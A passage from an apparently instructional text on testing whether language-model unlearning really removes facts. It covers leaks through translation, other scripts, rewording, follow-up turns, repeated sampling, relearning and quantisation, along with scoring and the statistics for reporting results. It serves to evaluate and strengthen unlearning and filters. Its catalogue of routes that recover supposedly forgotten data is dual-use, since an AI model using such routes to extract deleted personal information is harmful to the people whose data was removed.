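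Xiang and colleagues give more weight to the amount of training text, and unlearning in English did cause the most forgetting in their experiments. But when Qwen had learned about the authors in all five languages, unlearning in German lowered its English score to 56 and unlearning in Turkish to 63. Unlearning in Chinese, which they count among the languages with the most training text, lowered it only to 84.

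A shared script seems to matter at least as much as the other factors. German and Turkish use the Latin alphabet, as English does, and the romanised versions of Hindi and Chinese did better in cTOFU than the native scripts. Names may largely explain this. A German or Turkish question can contain "Mirela Kostrand" exactly as the English forget set does, while a Russian or Chinese one usually transliterates it. If training has tied the forgetting to those letters, changing them may be enough to avoid it. A tester could check this by asking the same Hindi question twice, with the name in Latin letters and then in Devanagari.

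These factors can help testers choose a varied set of languages when there are too many to test them all, but none predicts leaks reliably enough to replace testing.

Unlearning a tendency may transfer better between languages than unlearning facts. Farashah and colleagues also trained the model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invite a national stereotype. It then chose fewer stereotyped answers in every language they tested. The model may still have had the stereotypes, since a general habit of choosing "Unknown" would have the same effect. Similarly, if a method trains a model to say "I don't know" in English, a refusal that carries over into French looks like forgetting.

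### Unlearning in several languages

The obvious remedy is to include translations in the forget set. Xiang and colleagues tried this on the Qwen model that had learned the authors in all five languages:

| Unlearned in | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| English | 7 | 92 | 50 | 78 | 43 |
| English, German, Turkish | 1 | 42 | 1 | 34 | 3 |
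| English, Chinese, Russian | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 17 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unlearning in all five languages left almost no leaks, and each combination in the table lowered scores on retained facts by no more than 2 points. The choice of languages matters when only three are practical. English, German and Turkish, which all use Latin letters, left substantial leaks in Chinese and Russian. English, Chinese and Russian, which use three different scripts, left much less leakage in German and Turkish. The exact gaps are uncertain because these averages vary a good deal with the choice of forgotten authors. Some of the benefit may also come from more training, since using three languages triples the length of the forget set.

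Lizzo and Heck's earlier paper also supports the remedy. They unlearned in every available language except one, then tested the model in that one. The results were consistently better than after unlearning in a single language, whichever language they left out.

Unlearning in a second language doesn't guarantee that the model will forget in a third. Xiang and colleagues tested a Qwen model that had learned about the authors in English, Chinese and Russian, and unlearning in English and Chinese reduced the Russian score only from 87 to 71. A developer should include every language in which the training text is likely to contain the fact, then add languages that use different scripts. As with rewordings, the developer has to hold some languages out for testing.

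### When forgetting should stay in one language

So far, any answer in another language has counted as a failure. That is right for a deletion request, because someone who wants their address removed doesn't want it to remain available in French. But a developer might want to restrict information in one language only, for example to follow a rule that applies to a service in that language.

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark, CLLPU, to test both goals. In its "common-goal" setting, unlearning in one language should remove access in all ten languages. In its "language-conditioned" setting, the model should stop answering in the chosen language but keep answering in the other nine.

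The facts come from events and other topics that appeared after the release of Llama 3.1, the model tested, so it is unlikely to know them already. Shao and colleagues taught the model the facts in all ten languages, then applied unlearning in one language at a time. They asked about each fact in four wordings per language, which reduces the chance that one awkward translation determines the result.

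They also matched each fact to forget with a similar fact to keep. For example, they paired the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics with the closing ceremony. If a model has to forget the opening ceremony in German, it should still answer questions about the closing ceremony in German, and about both ceremonies in French. This checks whether unlearning has removed only the chosen fact or made the model worse at the whole subject.

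All six tested methods fell short in both settings. Forgetting didn't spread far enough when the goal was to remove access in every language, and it spread too far when the goal was to restrict access in one. Some models also lost many of the matched facts while keeping nearly all their general multilingual ability, so a general benchmark in each language would have missed the damage.

The same score can therefore be a pass or a fail, depending on the goal. In Farashah and colleagues' experiments, NPO had a limited effect outside English. This would be a serious weakness when the goal is to fulfill a deletion request, but an advantage when the goal is to restrict answers in English.

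A language-specific restriction shouldn't count as deletion, because the model still has the fact and anyone who can ask in another language can get it. Shao and colleagues present this setting as a stress test of control for the same reason. The setting also has no clear reference model. A model trained on the facts in nine languages might also be able to answer in the tenth, while one trained on them in no language would fail to answer in the nine where it should.

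### Building the language test

1. Decide whether the fact should disappear in every language or only in some. For a deletion request, include the languages that users speak, at least one that shares the script of the forget set but not its family, and several with other scripts. Leave some of them out of unlearning altogether.

2. Ask the original and reference models every question in every language before testing the unlearned model. In each language, calculate how much of the gap between those two models unlearning has closed. If the gap is small, report any leaks but don't count the language as a pass. With invented facts, the tester can teach the model in that language first, though this may make leaks more likely than they would be for a fact learned only in English.

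3. Check that each translation asks for the same fact. Shao and colleagues give the example of "which city" becoming "where", which would allow a country as an answer. They gave the translating model the underlying fact as well as the English question. A model that couldn't see the original then translated the result back into English for comparison. Fluent speakers should also check a sample. In cTOFU, reviewers accepted 99% of Italian translations but only 93% of romanised Chinese ones. An error rate of 7% could hide a small leak, since a question about the wrong fact can look like successful forgetting.

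4. Use every script in which people commonly write the language. For Hindi, that means native script, Latin letters, and native script with the person's name in Latin letters. Keep the spelling of the name consistent within each version, and check that the original model recognises it.

5. Vary the question and answer languages separately. For each fact, ask in English and in the other language, and request the answer in each, which gives four combinations. Asif and Amiri's translated questions, which requested English answers, covered only one of the three that involve another language. If the model ignores the instruction and answers in the wrong language, record the language it used. Start a new conversation each time.

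6. Ask about retained facts in the same languages and combinations, including facts closely related to the forgotten ones.

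## Scoring answers and counting attempts

Testers must decide whether each reply reveals the fact the model was meant to forget, such as whether "He kept bees for a living" reveals that Mirela Kostrand's father was a beekeeper. A large test produces tens of thousands of replies, so a program usually scores them, and it can miss a leak or report one that never happened.

### Word overlap, entailment and judges

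ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE that most unlearning benchmarks use, finds the longest series of words that a reply shares with the stored answer in the same order. The score is the length of that series divided by the length of the stored answer, so it falls between 0 and 1. The stored answer here, "Mirela Kostrand's father was a beekeeper", has six words.

| Reply | Words shared in order | Overlap | Implies the stored answer? |
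|---|---|---|---|
| He kept bees for a living. | a | 0.17 | Yes |
| Mirela Kostrand's father was a carpenter. | Mirela Kostrand's father was a | 0.83 | No |

Scoring by overlap with the stored answer can miss a leaked fact and give a wrong answer a high score. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) shows that both errors occur with real TOFU answers. In an example from *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a reply that named fantasy as the genre of a historical fiction author scored 0.8 on overlap and 0.83 on sentence-embedding similarity. Most words in such answers are what Yüce and colleagues call structural, meaning that a model would produce them without having seen the fact. Overlap works better on MUSE, where the stored answer may be as short as "100 gigabytes".

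An entailment model is a classifier that decides whether one text implies another. A tester can use it to check whether a reply implies the stored answer. If the stored answer is that someone's father was a beekeeper, the classifier should accept "He kept bees for a living", provided the tester includes the question so that it's clear who "he" is. A scorer that also requires the stored answer to imply the reply could miss a leak such as "Her father kept bees in Bergen", because being a beekeeper doesn't imply working in Bergen. A multilingual entailment model, such as the one Xiang and colleagues used, can also compare answers whose wording differs between languages.

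A language-model judge reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, and can follow more detailed instructions, but it can also report leaks that aren't there. Suppose the tester asks, "Is it true that Mirela Kostrand's father was a beekeeper?" and the model replies, "You mention that Mirela Kostrand's father was a beekeeper, but I know nothing about him." A judge might count this as a leak because the reply contains the correct answer, although the model only repeated what the tester wrote. The judge's instructions should therefore exclude information already in the prompt. They should also specify how to score a reply that lists several guesses, such as "a farmer, a beekeeper or a carpenter".

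### Scores based on probability

Measuring the probability of the stored answer avoids having to interpret a reply, but structural words can distort this score too. The usual correction for length takes the geometric mean of the word probabilities. If the first five words of the Kostrand answer each have a probability of 0.9 and "beekeeper" has 0.001, the score is

$$(0.9^5 \times 0.001)^{1/6} \approx 0.29$$

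A score of 29% suggests that the model remembers, when it would almost never complete the sentence correctly. Scoring "beekeeper" separately shows this.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* puts the probability on a scale set by two other models:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{reference}}}$$

An $R$ of 1 means that unlearning changed nothing, and an $R$ of 0 means that the unlearned model matches the reference model. A negative $R$ means that unlearning pushed the right answer below its level in a model that never learned it. This happened with gradient difference, which removed an average of 110% of the gap when both question and answer were in languages other than the one used for unlearning. The researchers compared methods at the first point in training where each had closed 95% of the gap in the language of unlearning, so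 that no method would look good merely because it produced gibberish.

TOFU's truth ratio compares the probabilities of wrong answers with that of the right one, so it can reveal a preference for the truth even when every answer is improbable. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the model still writes sensibly. A ratio near 1 could come from a coherent model that doesn't favor the right answer or from one that can no longer write about the author at all.

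The forget-quality test then checks whether the ratios differ detectably from the reference model's. The size of the difference it can detect depends on the number of questions. For the p-value to fall below 0.05, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions must be about 0.30 with 40 questions per model, but only about 0.10 with 400. The same degree of forgetting can therefore pass with two authors (40 questions) and fail with twenty (400 questions). The p-value also can't be converted into a number of leaked facts.

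### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, the tester has people label a sample of replies and compares their labels with the judge's. The labelers need to see the question, the correct answer and the reply, but not the judge's verdict or the name of the unlearning method. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) follows this pattern, though it studies deleting items from an AI agent's memory rather than from its weights. The researchers hid the judge's verdicts and chose a sample with roughly equal numbers of each verdict. The annotator agreed with the judge on 98 of 100 items.

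Singh and colleagues showed six people the judge's verdicts on 360 replies and asked whether each verdict was correct. All six gave the same answer for 96.7% of the replies. This figure measures how often the six agreed with one another after seeing the verdict, not the judge's accuracy.

Raw agreement says little when leaks are rare. If 20 of 1,000 replies leak, a judge that never reports a leak agrees with people 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

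$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judge that never reports a leak has a kappa of 0, while the judge of agent memory had 0.96.

Results from a balanced sample also need reweighting. People disagreed with the agent-memory judge on 1 of the 46 answers it had marked incorrect. Suppose an unlearning judge labels 20 of 1,000 replies as leaks and 980 as clean, and its clean labels are wrong at the same rate. It would miss about $980/46 \approx 21$ leaks, more than the 20 it flagged. One error in 46 answers is too little data to estimate the rate reliably, so people should check many more of the replies that the judge labels clean.

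Comparing several judges takes less work but gives weaker evidence, because the judges can make the same mistake. In *REDaCT* (2026), two judges chose the same one of four labels for 94 of 100 answers to forget-set questions. In *GRACE* (2026), agreement among three judges on whether an answer leaked was only 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The tester should also calculate agreement separately for each unlearning method. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that a judge comparing the general quality of replies was too harsh on one method and too lenient on another. Swapping the order of the two replies changed the judge's choice in 55% of comparisons, excluding those it called a tie in both orders.

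### Four kinds of non-answer

A reply that doesn't contain the fact can still mean very different things.

| Kind | Example | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't discuss private individuals. | The model may have the fact but withhold it |
| Professed ignorance | I don't know what her father did. | The model lacks the fact, or training taught it this phrase |
| Confident error | He was a carpenter. | The model is guessing, or another answer is slightly more probable |
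| Incoherent output | father the the of was | Unlearning damaged the model's ability to write about the subject |

None of these replies reveals the beekeeper, so a scorer that looks only for the right answer counts all four as forgetting.

The TOFU reference model typically gives confident wrong answers, because fine-tuning has taught it to answer questions about authors. Even if an unlearned model gives the same wrong answer, it may not have forgotten the right one. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv. With little randomness in the sampling, both the reference model and a model unlearned with NPO answered "Amos Golan". With more randomness, at least one of 128 replies from the NPO model gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David. A confident wrong answer about a real person can also cause harm.

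When a model says it doesn't know, users can interpret the reply more easily, but the model can also start saying this in response to questions it should answer. Singh and colleagues checked for this problem in JensUn, which trains a model to reply "No idea". Of 4,000 replies to questions the model should still answer, only 4.2% were refusals or degenerate text. This is encouraging, but the questions came from the retain set used in training, where the problem is least likely to occur.

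A model that produces incoherent output can get a perfect score for forgetting. On the same dataset of historical facts, gradient ascent reduced accuracy to zero on both the forget set and the retain set. Gradient difference scored much better, with 2% accuracy on the forget set and 57.5% on MMLU, close to the original model's 59.6%. But a judge preferred the original model's general replies by a wide margin, mostly because the unlearned model kept repeating single tokens. The damage did not show up in the MMLU score because the test only requires a model to choose a letter.

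The kind of non-answer a model gives can also depend on the question format. Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the WMDP biology questions. The model unlearned with NPO chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model and 63% for the RMU model. When the NPO model had to write its own answers, however, it produced strings of placeholders, which in one case turned into a request for a kitchen-appliance review. Its leak score stayed at zero however many times they sampled. Damage can also look like forgetting when a model becomes rigid, as the RMU model did in conversations, where it kept its answer after being told it was wrong.

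Coherence and leaks need separate labels. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* instructed people to mark very garbled text as gibberish even if the correct answer appeared in it. Such a reply should count as both incoherent and a leak. People and the automated judge disagreed about gibberish in only 4 of 278 cases, so the coherence label seems fairly easy to automate.

### The most probable reply and the worst of many

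Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step and so gives the same reply each time. Deployed models usually sample from the probabilities instead. A user can then ask the same question repeatedly and needs only one correct reply. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 20 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

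The average leakage is still 5%, which is the right figure for a user who asks once, but the worst of the 20 replies matters more to someone whose address should be gone from the model. Singh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to rewordings with their worst-case score.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k. Let $S_1, \dots, S_k$ be the leak scores, between 0 and 1, of $k$ independently sampled replies to one question. Then

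$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

If the scorer gives only 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one of the $k$ replies leaks. Its average over questions is a leak rate for $k$ attempts.

Sampling exactly $k$ replies and keeping the highest score would give an unbiased but noisy estimate. Reisizadeh and colleagues sample a larger number $n$, usually 200, and in effect average the highest score over every possible set of $k$ replies. When $c$ of the $n$ replies leak, this average is

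$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction being subtracted is the share of sets that contain no leak. With 10 leaks in 200 replies and $k = 20$, the estimate is 66%. For graded scores sorted from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}$ to $s_{(n)}$, the same average is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} s_{(j)} \binom{j-1}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They applied it to TOFU, the news part of MUSE and the biology part of WMDP. The table shows the percentage of 400 TOFU questions about twenty forgotten authors for which Llama-3.2-1B leaked the answer, according to an entailment model. BLUR-NPO is an earlier method by some of the same researchers.

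| Model | Greedy reply | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Reference model | 8.3 | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 29.5 | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

Switching from greedy decoding to a single sample makes little difference to most averages because two opposite changes nearly cancel out. For NPO, 81% of the questions didn't leak under greedy decoding, but an average of 10.7% of samples on these questions did. On the 19% that leaked under greedy decoding, only 62.4% of samples leaked.

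A supposedly forgotten fact can leak suddenly because one unlikely token makes the next ones likely. In a MUSE example, the answer was a driving-test fee of £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" a probability of 0.18. Once it had written the 4, the probability of "5" was 0.64, and the final zero had a probability of 0.86. These figures are averages from only two leaking replies.

The amount of extra leakage found by drawing more samples depends heavily on the sampling settings. Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, while top-p restricts the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The table uses 1.0 for both, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely increased with more samples, even at a temperature of 1.0, because a token with a probability above 0.2 is the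 only one that can be sampled if it is also the most probable.

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. The TOFU evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because the reference model, which never learned about TOFU's fictional authors, still "leaked" answers to 62% of the questions within 128 samples, more than the model unlearned with BLUR-NPO. As Singh and colleagues point out, some TOFU questions need only a yes or a no. Others have few plausible answers. In a MUSE example, the reference model gave the correct new number of a bus route, 669, probably because the question mentioned the old number, 666.

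Scoring errors also accumulate. If an entailment model wrongly flags 1% of replies as leaks, and its errors are independent, 72% of sets of 128 replies will contain at least one false leak. Someone should therefore read the replies that count as leaks. They should also compare the unlearned and reference models question by question, because BLUR-NPO's lower total could still include facts that the reference model never produces.

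### Training on the leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a remedy called RULE, short for Robust Unlearning under Leak@k. It starts with ordinary unlearning and then repeats three steps:

1. Sample several replies to each forget-set and retain-set question. On TOFU, they used 20 and 5.
2. Add the replies that leak to the forget set, and good replies to retained questions to the retain set.
3. Continue unlearning on the enlarged sets.

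After three rounds on TOFU, with gradient difference as the unlearning method, leakage was 0.1% with one sample and 4.1% with 128. The model also scored slightly higher than the original on retained questions, averaging 0.397 compared with 0.369. The whole process took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

The result is impressive, but RULE had an advantage in this test. Training and evaluation used the same questions, and the same kind of entailment score both selected the leaks and measured what remained. The MUSE test used new questions, which were harder. On these, starting from BLUR-NPO, RULE reduced the score for 128 samples from 0.79 to 0.68, but the score for one sample rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and the retained score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. At the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Reisizadeh and colleagues described RULE as "an initial step".

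The TOFU score is also far below the reference model's 62%. The privacy test in MUSE is designed to detect this kind of excessive suppression.

### Attempts that aren't independent

The 64% figure for 20 attempts assumes that every attempt on every fact has the same 5% chance of leaking. An average of 5% can arise in other ways:

- If 5% of the facts leak every time and the rest never do, 20 attempts recover only 5% of them.
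- If half the facts leak in 10% of attempts and the other half never do, 20 attempts recover about 44%.
- If there are 20 equally plausible occupations and the tester rejects each wrong one in turn, even a guesser finds the answer within 20 attempts.

Repeated samples of one question, each in a new conversation, are independent once the model and settings are fixed. But it is a mistake to apply the average success rate over many facts to each individual fact. Different rewordings of a question also tend to succeed or fail together, because they depend on the same stored fact and the same suppression. For both reasons, 20 attempts are less likely to recover a fact than the formula predicts. Feedback within a conversation can make recovery more likely, because each attempt narrows the options for the next.

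For NPO, applying the formula to the one-sample rate of 20.6% predicts that 84% of questions will leak within eight samples, but the measured figure was 48%. The prediction is too high because the questions that leak easily do so early, and later attempts mostly go to questions that rarely leak. Testers should therefore measure leakage at the number of attempts that matters instead of extrapolating from one.

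### What no leaks can support

Suppose 300 independent attempts produce no leaks. If the true leak probability per attempt were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If none of the attempts produces a leak, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

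The meaning of the 1% limit depends on how the tester chose the attempts. If all 300 are samples of one question, it is an upper limit on the probability that the question leaks at those sampling settings. If the tester tries 300 randomly chosen facts once each, it is an upper limit on the average leak probability across the wider set of facts, a few of which could still leak every time. Trying 15 facts 20 times each also takes 300 attempts but tests only 15 independent facts. If none of them leaks, up to 18% of the wider set could still leak every time.

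If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a user who makes 20 independent attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1% bound from 300 clean replies to English questions assumes that the scorer catches every leak. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to about 2%. The bound also doesn't cover Hindi questions, or conversations in which the user asks the model to think again.

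## Designing the full evaluation and stating its result

An evaluation starts from the claim that the developer wants to make. "The model has forgotten what Mirela Kostrand's father did" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify who might ask, what access they have or what would count as recovering the fact. Three common situations call for different tests:

| Situation | Who asks | Access | What counts as recovery |
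|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion request to a chatbot company | Ordinary users | Text messages | A reply that states or implies a fact the reference model can't produce |
| Hazardous knowledge in a hosted model | Someone who keeps trying | Text messages, including pasted documents | A usable answer, even if the reference model could also give it |
| A model that anyone can download | Anyone able to train it | The weights | A fact that returns after relearning on other facts, but not in the reference model |

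*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) also matches the measurement to the threat. The measure for ordinary use is how often the model reveals the information unintentionally, and for relearning it is how few resources someone needs to make the model useful at the forgotten task again. Feng and colleagues add that a test should reflect how people will use the model, so a four-option multiple-choice score isn't enough for a chatbot that writes its answers.

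### Three levels of testing

Lizzo and Heck propose three levels of evaluation, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Forgetting on the original questions, which is where most benchmarks stop.
2. Forgetting across access paths, such as rewordings, translations, other scripts, or images instead of text.
3. Resistance to deliberate recovery, including purpose-built prompts, extraction attacks and relearning.

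In their view, no amount of testing can certify deletion, and a fixed benchmark, though practical when wider testing is costly, is too narrow to support a privacy claim. However, a fixed benchmark also tests every method on the same questions, whereas developers who choose their own access paths can choose easy ones. Fixed benchmarks are therefore a good way to compare methods during development, but not a basis for promising deletion.

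The levels are a useful checklist, but passing a harder level doesn't guarantee passing an easier one. A model may resist relearning and still reveal the supposedly forgotten information in Hindi, so a tester has to run every level the claim requires.

### A plan for 200 facts

Suppose a developer has used English text to unlearn 200 facts about invented authors, including Kostrand, and offers the model as a chatbot. The tester prepares 22 prompts for each fact:

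| Test | Prompts per fact | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question in English, German, Russian, Hindi and Chinese | 5 | 1,000 |
| Rewordings in English | 10 | 2,000 |
| Direct question in four types of conversation | 4 | 800 |
| Composite questions | 3 | 600 |
| Total | 22 | 4,400 |

The four conversations could be a request to reconsider, a message that the first answer was wrong, a history of questions about other authors, and a history of questions about geography. With 10 samples per prompt, each model produces 44,000 final answers, so the original, unlearned and reference models produce 132,000 in total. Questions about retained facts add to this total.

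The evaluation needs little computing time. If a server writes 20 short answers a second, 132,000 answers take just under two hours, plus some time for the earlier turns of the conversations. The human work takes longer, because someone has to check 800 translated questions, which takes about 13 hours at one minute each, and then read the replies that the scorer marks as leaks.

### Combining the changes

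The plan above changes one thing at a time, but a real user might ask a reworded question in Hindi and then tell the model to think again. Testing every rewording in every language and every type of conversation takes $10 \times 5 \times 4 = 200$ prompts per fact, or 40,000 in total.

Crossing can reveal leaks that the separate tests miss, because several small effects can add up. Suppose the model's score for "beekeeper" is −4 after the direct question, and the sigmoid function turns scores into probabilities, as in the two-weight example. If rewording adds 1, translation adds 2 and a request to reconsider adds 2, the probabilities are:

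| Change | Score | Probability of "beekeeper" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.02 |
| Rewording | −3 | 0.05 |
| Translation | −2 | 0.12 |
| Request to reconsider | −2 | 0.12 |
| All three | 1 | 0.73 |

The effects may not add up like this. A combination can leak less than its parts, because a reworded question in a language the model knows poorly may be harder to understand. The original model's results on the same combinations show how much of a low score comes from this difficulty.

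The CLLPU benchmark by Shao and colleagues is a partly crossed test whose 64,000 questions combine four wordings with ten languages. Only one of the four wordings appears in training, so the other three test new phrasing in every language. The main score averages over the wordings, so it can hide a leak that occurs through only one wording.

Testing every fact with every combination of language, conversation and rewording would require 400,000 answers per model, or about 17 hours for three models at the same speed. Someone would also have to check 8,000 translated rewordings, which takes about 133 hours. A balanced sample takes much less time. For each fact, the tester draws 20 of the 200 combinations so that every pairing of language and conversation appears once and every rewording appears twice. Different facts get different draws, so each combination is tried on about 20 facts. This adds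 4,000 prompts to the original 4,400.

The sample finds widespread weaknesses well but often misses isolated ones. If a fact leaks reliably in 10 of the 200 combinations, the sample has about a two-thirds chance of including at least one. If it leaks in only one, the chance is 10%. When a combination such as Hindi with a request to reconsider produces more leaks than it does in the reference model, the tester should try it on all 200 facts. The tester should then calculate the combination's leak rate using only the facts added in that second round, because the combination was chosen for its high score in the first round, which may have been partly luck.

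### Tests with access to the weights

Two models can give almost the same answers while storing different knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions in both languages until the two nearly matched. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Relearning quickly revealed a difference that would have been very hard to detect by questioning the models.

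The gap can be large in bigger models too. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, a version of Llama-3-8B unlearned by representation rerouting, a relative of RMU, scored 26% on WMDP biology. The strongest of five input attacks raised the score only to 28%, while the strongest attack on the weights or activations raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

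The tester should retrain the unlearned model on half the facts, ask it about the other half, and give the reference model the same training, to rule out knowledge that the retraining supplied. Even if this shows that the facts were still stored, it doesn't show that a chatbot user could retrieve them by typing, because a user can't train the model or steer its activations.

Linear probes are quicker to run, but *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* points out that they can miss a fact stored in the weights if the question doesn't activate it.

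Fan and colleagues give settings that a tester can copy. For relearning, they train on the forget set for 100 steps with four examples per step. For unrelated fine-tuning, they train on arithmetic, film-review or sentence-comparison data for 250 steps with 32 examples per step. Across their twelve methods, resistance to adversarial prompts was more closely related to resistance to relearning than to resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Relearning is therefore the better choice if a tester has time for only one of these tests on a hosted model.

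The tester should also check retained knowledge after quantisation. On the Harry Potter books, 4-bit quantisation raised the forgotten-knowledge score of a model unlearned with NPO from 2.1 to 30.3, so the facts came back. For a model unlearned with RMU, it lowered that score from 24.4 to 8.2, but it also lowered the retained-knowledge score from 59.6 to 25.8. Quantisation had damaged the RMU model, so the drop in its forgotten-knowledge score is not evidence of better forgetting.

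### Reading mixed results

The invented results below follow the plan for 200 facts. Each figure is the number of facts that appeared in at least one reply.

| Test | Attempts per fact | Original | Unlearned | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question in English | 10 | 184 | 4 | 3 |
| English rewordings | 100 | 193 | 9 | 7 |
| Direct question in four other languages | 40 | 171 | 58 | 6 |
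| Conversations | 40 | 189 | 31 | 9 |
| Composite questions | 30 | 118 | 22 | 19 |
| Sampled combinations | 200 | 188 | 71 | 12 |
| Any of these | 420 | 198 | 97 | 34 |

On single English questions, reworded or not, the unlearned model is close to the reference model, so it would probably pass a benchmark like TOFU. But the translated questions recovered 58 facts, compared with 6 from the reference model, so the unlearned model still stores facts that it no longer states in English. If 51 of the 58 came out in Hindi, the developer would know to start with Hindi.

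The unlearned model also leaked facts in the conversations. The composite questions provide little evidence either way. The original model could answer questions about only 118 facts, and the unlearned model gave away 22 facts while the reference model gave away 19, so deduction and guessing could explain most of the leaks. The tester should still check whether both models gave away the same facts.

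Suppose that relearning on 100 of the facts restored 61 of the other 100, compared with 4 for the reference model. This result adds little here, because the Hindi answers had already shown that facts remained. It would matter more if every question-based test had matched the reference model. A developer who publishes the weights would then have failed. One who offers only a chatbot could still report that the tested questions recovered nothing extra, but should expect that some untested question might.

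If the 200 facts are a random sample from a larger forget set, the leak rate needs a margin of error. Fan and colleagues calculate theirs by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results and recalculating the score. Each fact has 420 attempts, and replies about the same fact are not independent, so the tester should redraw whole facts with all their replies. For 97 leaked facts out of 200, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 55%.

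### Writing the result statement

Lizzo and Heck recommend that benchmarks report which access paths they used to test a claim of forgetting. The reported result should also include the reference model's leak rate, because *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a TOFU reference model could answer some questions whose answers seemed hard to guess.

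For the invented results, the statement might read:

> Testers tried to recover 200 facts that the developer had unlearned using English text. They could send messages to the model but could not change its weights. They counted a fact as recovered if at least one reply stated or implied it without repeating it from the prompt. They made 420 attempts per fact at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, taking ten samples each of the direct question in English, German, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, ten English rewordings, four conversations, three composite questions, and 20 combinations of rewording, language and conversation. They recovered 97 facts (48.5%) from the unlearned model, 34 (17%) from a reference model trained without them, and 198 (99%) from the original. Seventy of the 97 never came from the reference model. Direct English questions recovered 4 facts and English rewordings 9, compared with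 3 and 7 from the reference model. Two people checked every reply scored as a leak and 1,000 scored as clean. In the same languages and conversations, the unlearned model still answered 93% of the retained questions that the original could answer. In a separate test, relearning on 100 of the facts restored 61 of the other 100, compared with 4 in the reference model. The testers did not try other languages, images or computer-optimised prompts. The results support the claim that the single English questions tested here recovered few more facts than they did from a model that never learned them, but not the broader claim that users cannot recover these facts.

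The statement includes the sampling settings and the number of attempts because both affect the leak rate. It also lists the untested paths so that the next tester knows where to look.

### What a developer can do after a failure

Widening the forget set is usually the easiest response. In the invented case, the developer would add Hindi questions and some conversations. Adding a language in which the model never learned the facts may have little effect. When Xiang and colleagues used German to make Qwen unlearn authors it had learned about in English, Chinese and Russian, its English score fell only from 97 to 82, and its Chinese and Russian scores fell by only 4 points each.

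A filter can block questions about the forgotten facts before they reach the model. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, sort the forget set into topics and have a language model write a refusal rule for each. The system compares each incoming question with the topics. If the question is close to one, a language model checks whether it matches the nearest rules. Pan and Wang compare this system with a simple classifier trained to recognise forget-set questions. The table gives the percentage of questions about twenty forgotten TOFU authors that each filter refused, and the percentage of retained questions that it refused by mistake.

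| Questions | Classifier, forgotten | Classifier, retained | ICCU, forgotten | ICCU, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 100 | 0 | 92.5 | 0.6 |
| Reworded | 92.0 | 0.2 | 94.0 | 1.4 |
| French | 49.2 | 0.1 | 93.8 | 1.8 |
| Russian | 11.3 | 0.2 | 94.5 | 4.9 |
| Chinese | 6.7 | 0.6 | 90.7 | 27.7 |

The classifier was perfect on the original questions but almost useless in Chinese, so a filter needs the same access-path tests as an unlearned model. ICCU did much better in Chinese, probably because it compares questions using a multilingual embedding model, but it also refused more than a quarter of the Chinese questions it should have let through. Even in English, it missed 30 of the 400 questions about forgotten authors (7.5%), and the model behind it can still answer them.

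The tests of ICCU with rewordings, translations and jailbreak prompts all used single messages. A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" doesn't mention Kostrand, so an input filter has to check the earlier conversation too. An output filter, which checks the reply, could catch "beekeeper" however the user had asked, though it might miss "honey". Like GUARD-IT, both kinds of filter work only if the model stays on the developer's own servers.

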